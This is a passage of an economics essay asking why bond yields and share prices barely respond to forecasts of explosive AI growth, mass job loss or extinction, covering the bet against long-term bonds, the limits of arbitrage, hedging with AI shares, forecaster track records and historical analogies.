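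They use share prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of another jump after 2030. The dividend yield on the S&P 500 is 1.06%, and they assume investors want a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, so total payouts probably don't have to grow that fast.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. It could also be a race in which each company builds enough to win a market that only one can dominate. In either case, productivity would improve less than they estimate. They also note that the estimate would be too low if cautious managers invest too little or companies limit construction to keep prices high.

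Even the most optimistic outcome that Wachter and Wachter consider falls short of what some company leaders predict. In May 2026 Musk said that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. Reaching that output would take roughly three more jumps instead of two. The scale of AI spending is therefore evidence that managers expect AI to be very profitable, but not that they accept their industry's boldest forecasts.

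In the model, heavy AI spending can also coexist with a fairly calm bond market. Uncertainty about growth offsets part of the upward pressure on interest rates, which rise by only about half a percentage point even after two further jumps. The rates in the table leave out the two years in which another jump is most likely. The same formula would raise one-year rates by roughly 2.5 to 5 points in those years, but that would add only about 0.2 points to a thirty-year yield. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise.

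A thirty-year real yield of about 3% is hard to reconcile with confidence in growth of 30% a year, but it is easily consistent with the growth that this spending requires. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco were investing tens of billions of dollars in the belief that another industrial revolution was close, but he didn't think that either they or the bond market would necessarily be proved wrong soon. He said AI companies could make a lot of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s, even if the economy grew by far less than 30% a year.

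## What an investor who believes a forecast can do with it

Investors who believe a forecast about AI may have no good way to profit from it. If that is why forecasts move prices so little, a price that doesn't move is weak evidence that investors disbelieve the forecast. This explanation is strongest for investors who expect extinction, because they cannot buy a contract that would pay out. Those who expect rapid growth can bet against long-term bonds, and those who expect mass job loss can buy shares in AI companies, though perhaps not in the ones that will gain most.

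### Rapid growth and the bet against bonds

If expectations of rapid growth raise real interest rates, as the standard theory predicts, long-term bonds will lose value once other investors share those expectations. The obvious trade is to short those bonds. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues suggested this trade to anyone who believed in short timelines, and noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds.

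The prices of bonds that make a single payment at maturity move the most, because these bonds have no interest payments to cushion them (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). Suppose such a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. At a real yield of 2.75%, the level in late March 2026, it is worth 100 / 1.0275³⁰, or $44.31. If the yield jumps to 4.75%, it is worth $24.85, a loss of 44%.

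The table shows the result for someone who shorts $100 worth of this bond at 2.75%. It assumes the cash from the sale earns 1% a year after inflation and after the fee for borrowing the bonds. All amounts are in today's money.

| Real yield | Cost of buying the bonds back | Cash from the sale | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 4.75% after one year | $58.75 | $101.00 | +$42.25 |
| Rises to 4.75% after ten years | $89.20 | $110.46 | +$21.26 |
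| Stays at 2.75% for one year | $102.75 | $101.00 | −$1.75 |
| Stays at 2.75% for ten years | $131.17 | $110.46 | −$20.71 |
| Falls to 1.75% after one year | $136.44 | $101.00 | −$35.44 |
| Falls to 1.75% after one year, then rises to 4.75% after two | $61.54 | $102.01 | +$40.47 |

Waiting ten years for the rise halves the profit, because by then the bond has only twenty years left, which makes its price less sensitive to the yield, and its value has grown by 2.75% a year. A year without any change costs only $1.75, while a quick rise to 4.75% earns about $42, so the bet makes money on average if the yearly chance of such a rise is above about 4% and other movements in yields cancel out. Someone who takes the AI Futures Project's dates seriously would presumably put the chance much higher.

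The bigger problem is that yields also move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. In February 2026 the Treasury sold a new thirty-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of 2.473%, which implies a price of about $98. By the August auction its price before inflation adjustment was $88.32, according to TipsWatch, which attributed the fall to the Iran war and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Someone who had shorted the bond because of an AI forecast would have made money for one of those other reasons. Their profit would have been about $6, less than the fall in price, because inflation had added about 3% to what they owed and they had to cover one interest payment.

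The same bet lost money in the autumn. The ordinary thirty-year yield fell from a closing high of 5.664% on 5 October to 5.295% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A fall of that size raises the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment by about 11%. During those seven weeks, the AI Futures Project published its November update, which made its forecast more dramatic.

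MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes October's fall in yields to investors who bought government bonds for safety as AI shares sold off. An investor who owned AI shares and had shorted bonds because they expected rapid growth would have lost on both at once. A scare about AI can hurt both bets, so holding the two together may not spread the risk.

The government can also act against short sellers. Kotok says the US Treasury tried in September to buy back up to $6 billion of its long-term debt, which should push prices up. The attempt failed because too few owners offered to sell.

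An investor who is right about growth can still be wrong about bond yields. In the model that Marginal Revolution described, yields fall slightly even though growth soars. A fall of 10 basis points, about the size that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI model releases, costs a short seller of the thirty-year bond about 3%. If that pattern continues, the short position loses money whenever AI advances towards the outcome the investor expects.

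An investor who already owns long-term bonds can still sell them and buy short-term ones, which requires no borrowing and can't lead to a forced sale. In early December 2026, a two-year Treasury bond yielded 4.86% and a ten-year one 5.07%, EconoTimes reported. Switching would therefore cost about a fifth of a percentage point a year in yield, which is small compared with the losses it would avoid if yields jump. Insurers and pension funds have a better reason to keep long-term bonds, because they need them to match their obligations. Kotok suspects that this is why so few owners sold to the Treasury. Many other investors have no such obligations, so the difficulty of shorting bonds does not explain why they continue to own long-term ones.

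The sums at stake are also large. Chow and colleagues estimated that if real rates rose by three percentage points, privately held US government debt would lose about 12% of its value, or about $2 trillion of the $17 trillion then outstanding. Bonds with more than ten years left accounted for slightly more than half of the loss. The estimate treats price changes as proportional to yield changes, which exaggerates losses on the longest bonds. For a fund with a duration (sensitivity to yields) of 20 years, the method gives a loss of 60%, but the true figure is closer to 45%. Even so, professional investors would have strong reasons to look for a way to make this trade.

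### Clients who leave before the bet pays

Most professional investors manage other people's money, and those people may withdraw it before a correct bet pays off. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines how this can keep a price wrong. In textbooks, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, without taking any risk or using any of one's own money.

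The first example in "The Limits of Arbitrage" is a contract to deliver German government bonds, which costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges, and will earn 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000 marks, the trader must immediately pay in another 5,000. A trader who doesn't have the money must close the position at a loss, even though the prices will certainly meet eventually.

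Clients make this worse. They often can't judge a fund's strategy, so they judge the manager by recent results. When a price moves further from its true value, the manager's expected profit increases, but the clients see only a loss and may withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny argue that this can be a reasonable response to not knowing whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent. In their model, if a fund has F₁ to invest and turns each dollar into x dollars, it has

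F₂ = F₁ × (ax + 1 − a)

for its next investment. The number a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money, and if it is larger, they withdraw after a loss.

Suppose a fund with $100 million shorts $100 million of the thirty-year bond, and the real yield falls to 1.75% in the first year. The fund loses about $35 million. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $35 million, leaving the fund with $30 million. The yield then rises to 4.75%, as the manager had predicted, and the fund earns about 56% on its smaller position, or $17 million. The clients lose $18 million overall. If they had let the manager keep the original position, they would have made about $40 million. A manager who expects such withdrawals will bet less from the start.

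Lenders can end a bet as abruptly as clients can. Losses on borrowed money forced Aschenbrenner's fund to sell its public shares. Some firms don't make such bets at all. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post wrote that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would make a multi-year bet on interest rates with the firm's money, and that a trader who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

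Professionals may also do better by going along with a price they think is wrong. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds owned a lot of technology shares during the boom of the late 1990s. The funds profited from the rise and avoided much of the fall by selling shares before they dropped. A fund that expects explosive growth in 2030 could own long-term bonds in 2027 and plan to sell them before other investors do.

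These limits can explain why a small group of investors who believe a forecast fails to correct a price, but not why prices would stay the same if most investors believed it. In that case, the price would change as soon as bond owners refused to hold their bonds at the old yield, without anyone needing to borrow or rely on patient clients.

### Job loss and AI shares as insurance

Someone who expects AI to take their job has reason to buy shares in companies that would profit from AI. The investment pays off if the profits go to companies whose shares the person can buy. It can fail if competition passes the gains to customers, or if the person loses the job during a slump in AI shares and has to sell them to pay the rent.

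Buyers with this motive would raise the price of AI shares out of fear. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models what they would pay. The model assumes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. They are left with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of what they consumed before. Total dividends grow by half, and AI companies' share of them rises from 15% to 32%, so AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' become only 1.2 times as large.

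With Chen's assumed risk aversion (γ = 4), an extra dollar is worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to a household after the singularity as before it. AI shares then pay 3.2 times as many dollars, each worth 3.2 times as much, so a 1% chance of this counts about as much to a buyer as a 10% chance of an ordinary payout. The table shows the resulting share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

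| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction | Other shares, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In this model, a warning about mass job loss could raise the price of AI shares, because the shares act as insurance. The risk of extinction lowers the price, because insurance is useless to someone who dies. A rise in AI shares after an alarming forecast could therefore come from investors who welcome what it predicts or from investors who dread it.

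The idea is sound, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In Chen's model, a warning that raised the perceived yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1% would make AI shares 71% more expensive. For a bigger leap, in which output grows tenfold and household consumption halves, the model gives no finite price. This scenario is closer to what the AI Futures Project describes, so the model breaks down for the kind of forecast it would be most useful to test.

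AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface lists several of its faults. One is a proposition that is false unless extinction is left out. It says that people who can't insure themselves against AI may prefer to block it, even if they would probably gain from it. If that is right, a warning that convinces people could affect elections or regulation but have little effect on share prices.

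Households in Chen's model can buy only partial insurance, because founders and early investors own much of the capital that would gain, and other gains would go to companies that don't exist yet. If households could buy all the capital that would gain, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra value of public AI shares would disappear. This part of the model has become easier to test, since SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public in 2026, though OpenAI remains private. If the model is right, shares of AI companies that were already public should lose some of their appeal as insurance as more laboratories list.

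Being able to invest in the laboratories would not help people who have little to invest. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, has $20,000 in savings, and expects AI to halve their salary. If they can safely spend 4% of their investments each year, they would need $750,000 to replace the lost $30,000. Their savings would have to grow more than 37-fold, but dividends on AI shares grow only about threefold in Chen's main example. Because they have so little to invest, the people most exposed to job loss may have almost no effect on share prices even if they fully believe a warning.

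### Why nobody can insure against extinction

An investor who expects a disaster usually buys something that pays out if it happens, such as default insurance or an option that gains value when share prices crash, but no such contract can pay out after human extinction.

Belief in a risk of extinction could even make such insurance slightly cheaper. Suppose an option pays $100 if the share market halves within a year, and investors put the chance of that at 2%. Ignoring interest and any extra charge for risk, they will pay $2. If they then come to believe there is a 10% chance that everyone dies before the option can pay out, it is worth only $1.80 to them. So the low price of protection against a crash is not evidence that investors dismiss warnings of extinction.

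Chow and colleagues reply that believers have two other ways to act. The first is to short bonds, betting that other investors will become afraid. If the danger becomes obvious before the disaster, people will stop saving, bond yields will rise, and the short seller can profit while there is still time to spend the money. The bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before bond prices change. Chow and colleagues argue that someone who refuses the bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover will be very sudden and that investors are bad at anticipating it.

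They are right that the possibility of sudden extinction is a poor reason to refuse the trade. An investor who dies before yields rise has lost only the cost of waiting, $1.75 a year in the example above. A better reason is that the profit may be of little use to the investor. Another commenter on their post imagined having eight-figure assets and three years of normal life left, and doubted that this would attract enough people to move the market. Someone who wants to pay for AI safety research would value the money more, but only if it arrived early enough to make a difference.

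The second option is to save less or borrow, which works even if other investors never become alarmed. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and whose income will stay the same if it survives. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay $5 on average, so they should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. They could spend the money on themselves or, as Chow and colleagues suggest, give it to AI safety work.

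At less extreme probabilities, borrowing is much less attractive. If someone would be content to borrow at a real rate of 3% without any extinction risk, but their bank charges 8%, the loan makes sense only if they put the yearly chance of extinction above about 5%, or 40% over a decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would justify paying only about one percentage point extra. If the forecast is wrong, the borrower still has to repay the debt. A person who also fears losing their job to AI has a good reason to save rather than borrow.

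Saving less is easier because it doesn't require a loan. If enough people did it, yields would rise. But if 1% of savers, with average incomes, cut their saving by half, total saving would fall by only 0.5%, too little to detect in bond yields. Extinction warnings could therefore have convinced a fair number of people without visibly affecting yields, but they can't have convinced most bondholders, unless those bondholders kept saving as before.

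### Whether the winnings would keep their value

Even an investor who chose the right assets might not benefit from the gains. Governments could tax or seize the profits of AI companies, the broker or exchange that owes the investor money could fail, or AI could make goods so plentiful that money hardly matters. OpenAI has given its investors a similar but milder warning about money after AGI.

Heavy taxes seem the most likely of these. In Chen's tenfold leap, households that get no help consume half as much as before. If the government takes 30% of what AI's owners consume and wastes more than a quarter of that, households consume 3.5 times as much as before. People who expected such a policy would have less need to own AI shares, and those who did own them would keep less of the gain. Both effects would lower share prices today, even if investors fully accepted a forecast of explosive growth.

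Doubts about whether property rights will hold weaken the bond bet less. If an investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winnings will be worth anything, the expected profit from a quick rise in yields falls from about $42 to $21, and the yearly chance of such a rise must be about 8%, rather than 4%, to justify the bet. This probably overstates the problem, because yields should rise when investors start to expect the upheaval, while money and courts still work as usual. Shareholders who plan to hold their shares until the profits arrive have more to worry about.

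The same doubts are a reason not to lend. Someone who thinks that money may mean nothing in 2045 should be reluctant to buy a government bond that repays them in 2056, and would want a higher yield if they did. Doubts about property and money can therefore help explain why investors who believe in transformative AI don't pay even more for AI shares, but not why they would accept a real yield of about 3% on a thirty-year bond.

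## Why investors may doubt or overlook forecasts

Obstacles to trading can't explain why most owners of long-term government bonds still accept a real yield of about 3%. Perhaps they don't believe forecasts of explosive growth or extinction, or haven't given them much thought. Either could be reasonable, since forecasters have often been wrong about AI and some profit from what they predict.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

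Most of the AI forecasts that researchers can now check were too cautious, which gives investors little reason to discount them as too bold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the first answers from a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The table compares some of these forecasts, and one from Metaculus, with what happened.

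| Subject | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% |
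| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 |

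The tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four questions about AI progress, while the specialists gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also underestimated progress by the widest margins in a contest that researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Metaculus crowd did better in that contest.

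Metaculus forecasters were badly wrong about when the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, would be proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The platform's estimate was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s in July (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Some participants had not updated their answers for a while, so the forecasters' real expectation was probably earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

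People betting real money on mathematics were also unprepared for the proof. Before it, betting market prices implied a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028. Within about a week, the implied chance rose above 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that progress had run at 70–90% of the pace predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American laboratories had not secured themselves against professional criminals. Still, slightly overestimating the pace in a detailed scenario is a much smaller error than giving a 2.3% chance to something that happens.

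One good reason for investors to discount forecasts is that specialists often expect too much of new technology. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist thought that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Someone who discounted every expert technology forecast equally would have predicted carbon removal well but AI badly.

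Another reason for doubt is that a forecaster's good record on capability doesn't show whether their forecasts of danger are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people answered the short-run questions and how likely they thought various long-run catastrophes were. An investor therefore can't use the table above to choose between a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%.

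Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it tracks moved their predicted date for general AI earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. An investor who traded on each revision would have had to reverse the trade within months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups' predictions and concluded that none seemed especially reliable.

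If investors were discounting forecasts because of past errors, they should now give more weight to the forecasters who did best. There is no clear sign that they do, though AI shares were too volatile in November 2026 for their reaction to the AI Futures Project's latest update to be a good test.

### Capable AI without explosive growth

An investor who trusts the experts still has to choose between them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. Metaculus' date in November was April 2030. Definitions can't explain all of this gap of nearly twenty years, though they do differ. The panel's definition required AI to outperform a very good professional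 at almost every task in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

The same panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks up to about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

When advanced AI arrives matters less to a bond investor than what would happen to the economy afterwards. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public to forecast growth under three scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists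 gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, against 2.5% in their overall forecast. The AI professionals expected 5.3%.

These answers could explain stable bond yields better than disbelief in AI can. In the standard formula with γ = 1, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% raises the real interest rate by one percentage point. An investor who shared the median economist's view and was certain of the rapid scenario would therefore want about one extra percentage point of yield. If the same investor gave that scenario a 14% chance, they would want about 0.14 points, which is too little to detect.

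Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run economic outcomes came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. Economists pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, possible shortages of infrastructure and the modest effect of earlier technologies on growth. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

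The economists could be wrong about this, as superforecasters were about mathematics. Although growth of 3.5% has plenty of precedents, the rapid scenario has none. Some AI professionals forecast growth well above 10%, which the median doesn't show. The sample is also small, with 121 experts remaining from the 4,866 the researchers contacted.

If investors believe AI will be capable but doubt that it will cause explosive growth, bond prices should barely move when a new model comes out and should respond much more to productivity figures. The falls in yields around model releases count against this explanation, unless they have another cause.

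### What forecasters stand to gain

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI will arrive by 2030, and the head of a laboratory then predicts that it will. If laboratory heads would make this prediction 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the investor should raise the estimate only to about 23%. If the prediction came instead from a forecaster with nothing to sell, who would make it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the investor should raise the estimate to 50%. An investor can therefore almost ignore a laboratory head's confident prediction without believing that the speaker is dishonest or that general AI is impossible.

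Fortune (2025) reported that many AI researchers regard the laboratory heads' predictions as marketing, and the predictions help to justify enormous investment. The heads' changes of tone give investors another reason for doubt. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general AI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

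Warnings of danger can serve a commercial purpose too. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which makes the danger a reason to buy. Critics also suspect laboratories of exaggerating danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Investors don't seem to expect strict rules to help the industry's leaders, since they sold AI shares in early November 2026 when they feared regulation. But Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so nobody could tell whether investors expected it to lose less than other companies.

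If investors doubt a speaker's motives, they should respond most to warnings that could hurt the speaker. Amodei's call for a slowdown is consistent with this, since he made it shortly before Anthropic sold shares. But investors also had another reason to listen, because he helps decide how many chips the company buys.

A warning in a prospectus is harder to dismiss as publicity because shareholders can sue over it. Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophe, yet its shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If the prospectus had persuaded investors that the company meant the warning, some of them should have become less willing to buy. Perhaps buyers already believed it, or expected profits large enough to outweigh the risk. They may also have taken the warning for legal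 routine. The chart in Mills shows that Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words to list its own risks, so very long risk lists are not unique to companies that warn of danger to humanity.

Doubts about motives can't explain why investors would ignore forecasters with nothing to sell, but those forecasters mostly make milder predictions. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's answers fell far short of the laboratory heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An investor who listens only to disinterested experts will therefore expect slower progress, even though the laboratory heads have so far predicted its pace more accurately.

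### Forecasts that don't fit a valuation model

Analysts value a company by estimating its sales, costs and profits over the next several years. A prediction that AI will match human experts by 2030 includes none of these numbers. Analysts would still have to estimate what customers will pay for the AI and how soon competitors will copy it.

The Riemann proof shows that a spectacular result can have little effect on a valuation. Alpöge announced it about nine years before the date forecast on Metaculus, on a Friday just after the market had closed and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, reports that the after-hours price hardly moved, and quotes Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who observed that solving an old problem in pure mathematics "does not immediately widen Anthropic’s operating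 margins". After-hours prices over a weekend are a limited test, and AI shares swung sharply in both directions when the exchange reopened. Still, if investors saw no profit in the proof itself, they had even less reason to respond to a forecast of one.

*AI 2027* predicts enormous changes within a few years, so distant dates can't be the main reason investors doubt or overlook forecasts. Adding numbers wouldn't necessarily help. Karger and colleagues give forecasts of growth, productivity and employment at two dates, which is what an analyst would want to know about the economy. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. Those losses are serious, but an analyst could enter them in a model without changing its estimates of most share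 prices very much.

An experiment could test whether investors overlook a forecast because they doubt it or because they can't tell how it would affect particular companies. Researchers could ask analysts to translate one capability forecast into profit estimates for forty companies, then publish the estimates for twenty chosen at random. If only those twenty companies' shares moved, investors had accepted the forecast but had not known how to apply it.

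### Old news told vividly

Investors can't read everything, so a forecast can be public for months before most of them think about it. They can overlook even company earnings at first, especially when the weekend is near. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found in 2009 that the immediate price response to earnings announced on a Friday was 15% smaller than on other days, and the delayed response was 70% larger.

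A well-known case of late attention involved EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company whose experimental drugs shrank tumours in mice. When the journal *Nature* published the results in November 1997, the shares rose 28% to $15.25. By Friday 1 May 1998 they had fallen to about $12. That Sunday the *New York Times* ran a hopeful article about the drugs, and on Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price. In the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the company's finance chief said that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings.

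Investors traded 23.5 million EntreMed shares that Monday, although only 12.3 million existed, according to Strickland. By Friday the price had fallen to $33.25, according to Time's *The Hope & The Hype*. The *New York Times* had covered the research six months earlier. Medical Economics' *Attention grabbing* suggests that the first article had so little effect because it made fewer claims, whereas the second used the word "cure". In a 2001 study of the case, Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev found that the shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks and that other biotechnology shares also rose.

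In a 2011 study, the economist Paul Tetlock measured how closely each news story about a company repeated earlier ones. Prices responded less to repetitive stories, and those responses tended to partly reverse in the following week.

Citrini and Shah's essay resembles the second EntreMed article. It appeared on a Sunday, told a vivid story, and described a danger to office workers that Amodei had described nine months earlier. If investors sold because the essay caught their attention, the affected shares should have partly recovered within a week or two, and companies the essay named should have fallen much further than equally vulnerable ones it left out. If they sold because the reasoning was new to them, the losses should have lasted and spread to similar companies. The Iran war began too soon afterwards for anyone to check whether the shares recovered.

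The comparison with EntreMed has limits. Far more professionals follow DoorDash than followed EntreMed, a biotechnology company with 12 million shares, and DoorDash's 6.6% fall was far smaller than EntreMed's rise. The essay also added to the old idea by describing how cheap software could take away particular companies' profits. Vivid stories usually contain such details, so it is hard to tell whether investors respond to the attention a story receives or to its content.

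Some evidence suggests that AI gets less attention than forecasters expect. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but Epoch AI puts the true figure at about 0.6%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also calls public interest the AI Futures Project's biggest error. But this evidence is about the public's concerns, and professional investors have much more reason to follow AI.

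### Believers in AI shares and sceptics in bonds

Different people may set the prices of AI companies and government bonds. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that his work on interest rates grew out of debates with friends in San Francisco, who expected AI to soon bring either untold prosperity or extinction. People there had changed careers and built organisations around such beliefs. The trade publication Risk.net described bond investors differently, headlining an article on falling yields around early model releases *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*.

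Investors who believe the forecasts have enough money to set the price of an AI laboratory, but not of US government debt. Even at its peak of $45 billion, Aschenbrenner's fund was worth about 0.14% of the roughly $32 trillion market value of that debt. If the fund had bet everything against long-term bonds, yields would hardly have moved.

However, profession is a poor guide to who the believers are. Karger and colleagues found that differences between economists, AI professionals and superforecasters were small compared with the disagreements within each group. Optimists may therefore be a minority in every profession, and their optimism may be why they buy AI shares. This is a guess, because neither study of expert opinion surveyed investors as a group.

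If stock and bond investors really do hold different beliefs about AI, those who own the most AI shares should also own the fewest long-term bonds, after allowing for their age and obligations. Records of large funds' holdings could show whether they do. Many pension funds and insurers own both, which suggests either that people within the same institution disagree about AI or that the institution expects AI to be profitable without transforming the economy.

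### The pandemic warnings of early 2020

In 2020, for example, investors heard public warnings about Covid-19 weeks before stock prices fell. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 then rose by about 3% to a record on 19 February, before falling 34% by 23 March.

Investors who seemed to ignore the pandemic warnings may instead have judged a pandemic unlikely. Earlier alarms, over SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014, had done no lasting harm to American shares. If investors saw a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 34%, that risk should have lowered the index by only 3.4%, an effect that ordinary good news could have hidden.

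Some investors did act early. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) found that shares in American companies with close ties to China were already doing worse than others while the virus was mainly a problem in China, a difference that a market index alone would not have shown. Prices moved first for the companies whose profits were most directly exposed to the danger, as they did after the AI warnings of 2026.

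The pandemic is a poor model for AI in other respects. Investors could check a pandemic forecast against new figures almost at once, because infections could double within days, but they can't check a claim about 2030 that quickly. A pandemic also offers almost no prospect of a boom, whereas the same AI forecast may include both an economic boom and a disaster. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020, so investors who ignored every warning and kept their shares lost nothing in the end, which may have taught them to ignore the next one.

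### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Nuclear war is closer to the extinction case, and economists have measured how fear of it affected saving. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to postpone spending, and tested this on US saving since the Second World War. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of the population that thought a world war likely. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found in telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving.

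All three studies point towards less saving, as the interest rate argument requires. Chow and colleagues' paper describes the opposite, which seems to be a mistake.

The effect across countries is implausibly large. If only the newly frightened 10% changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut saving by 41% of their income. Something else about the more fearful countries probably explains part of the difference. The survey of individuals avoids that problem and controls for many personal characteristics, but people anxious about war may still differ from others in ways that affect how they handle money.

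If fear of AI worked the same way, saving should fall and real yields should rise as the fear spreads. US households are saving unusually little and real yields are high, but rising share prices are a simpler explanation for the low saving.

The comparison is also imperfect because AI, unlike nuclear war, could make people rich or put them out of work even without a catastrophe. Someone who takes AI warnings seriously may have reason to save less because they fear extinction, but more because they fear unemployment. These effects could cancel out, leaving a household's saving unchanged even if it believed the entire forecast.
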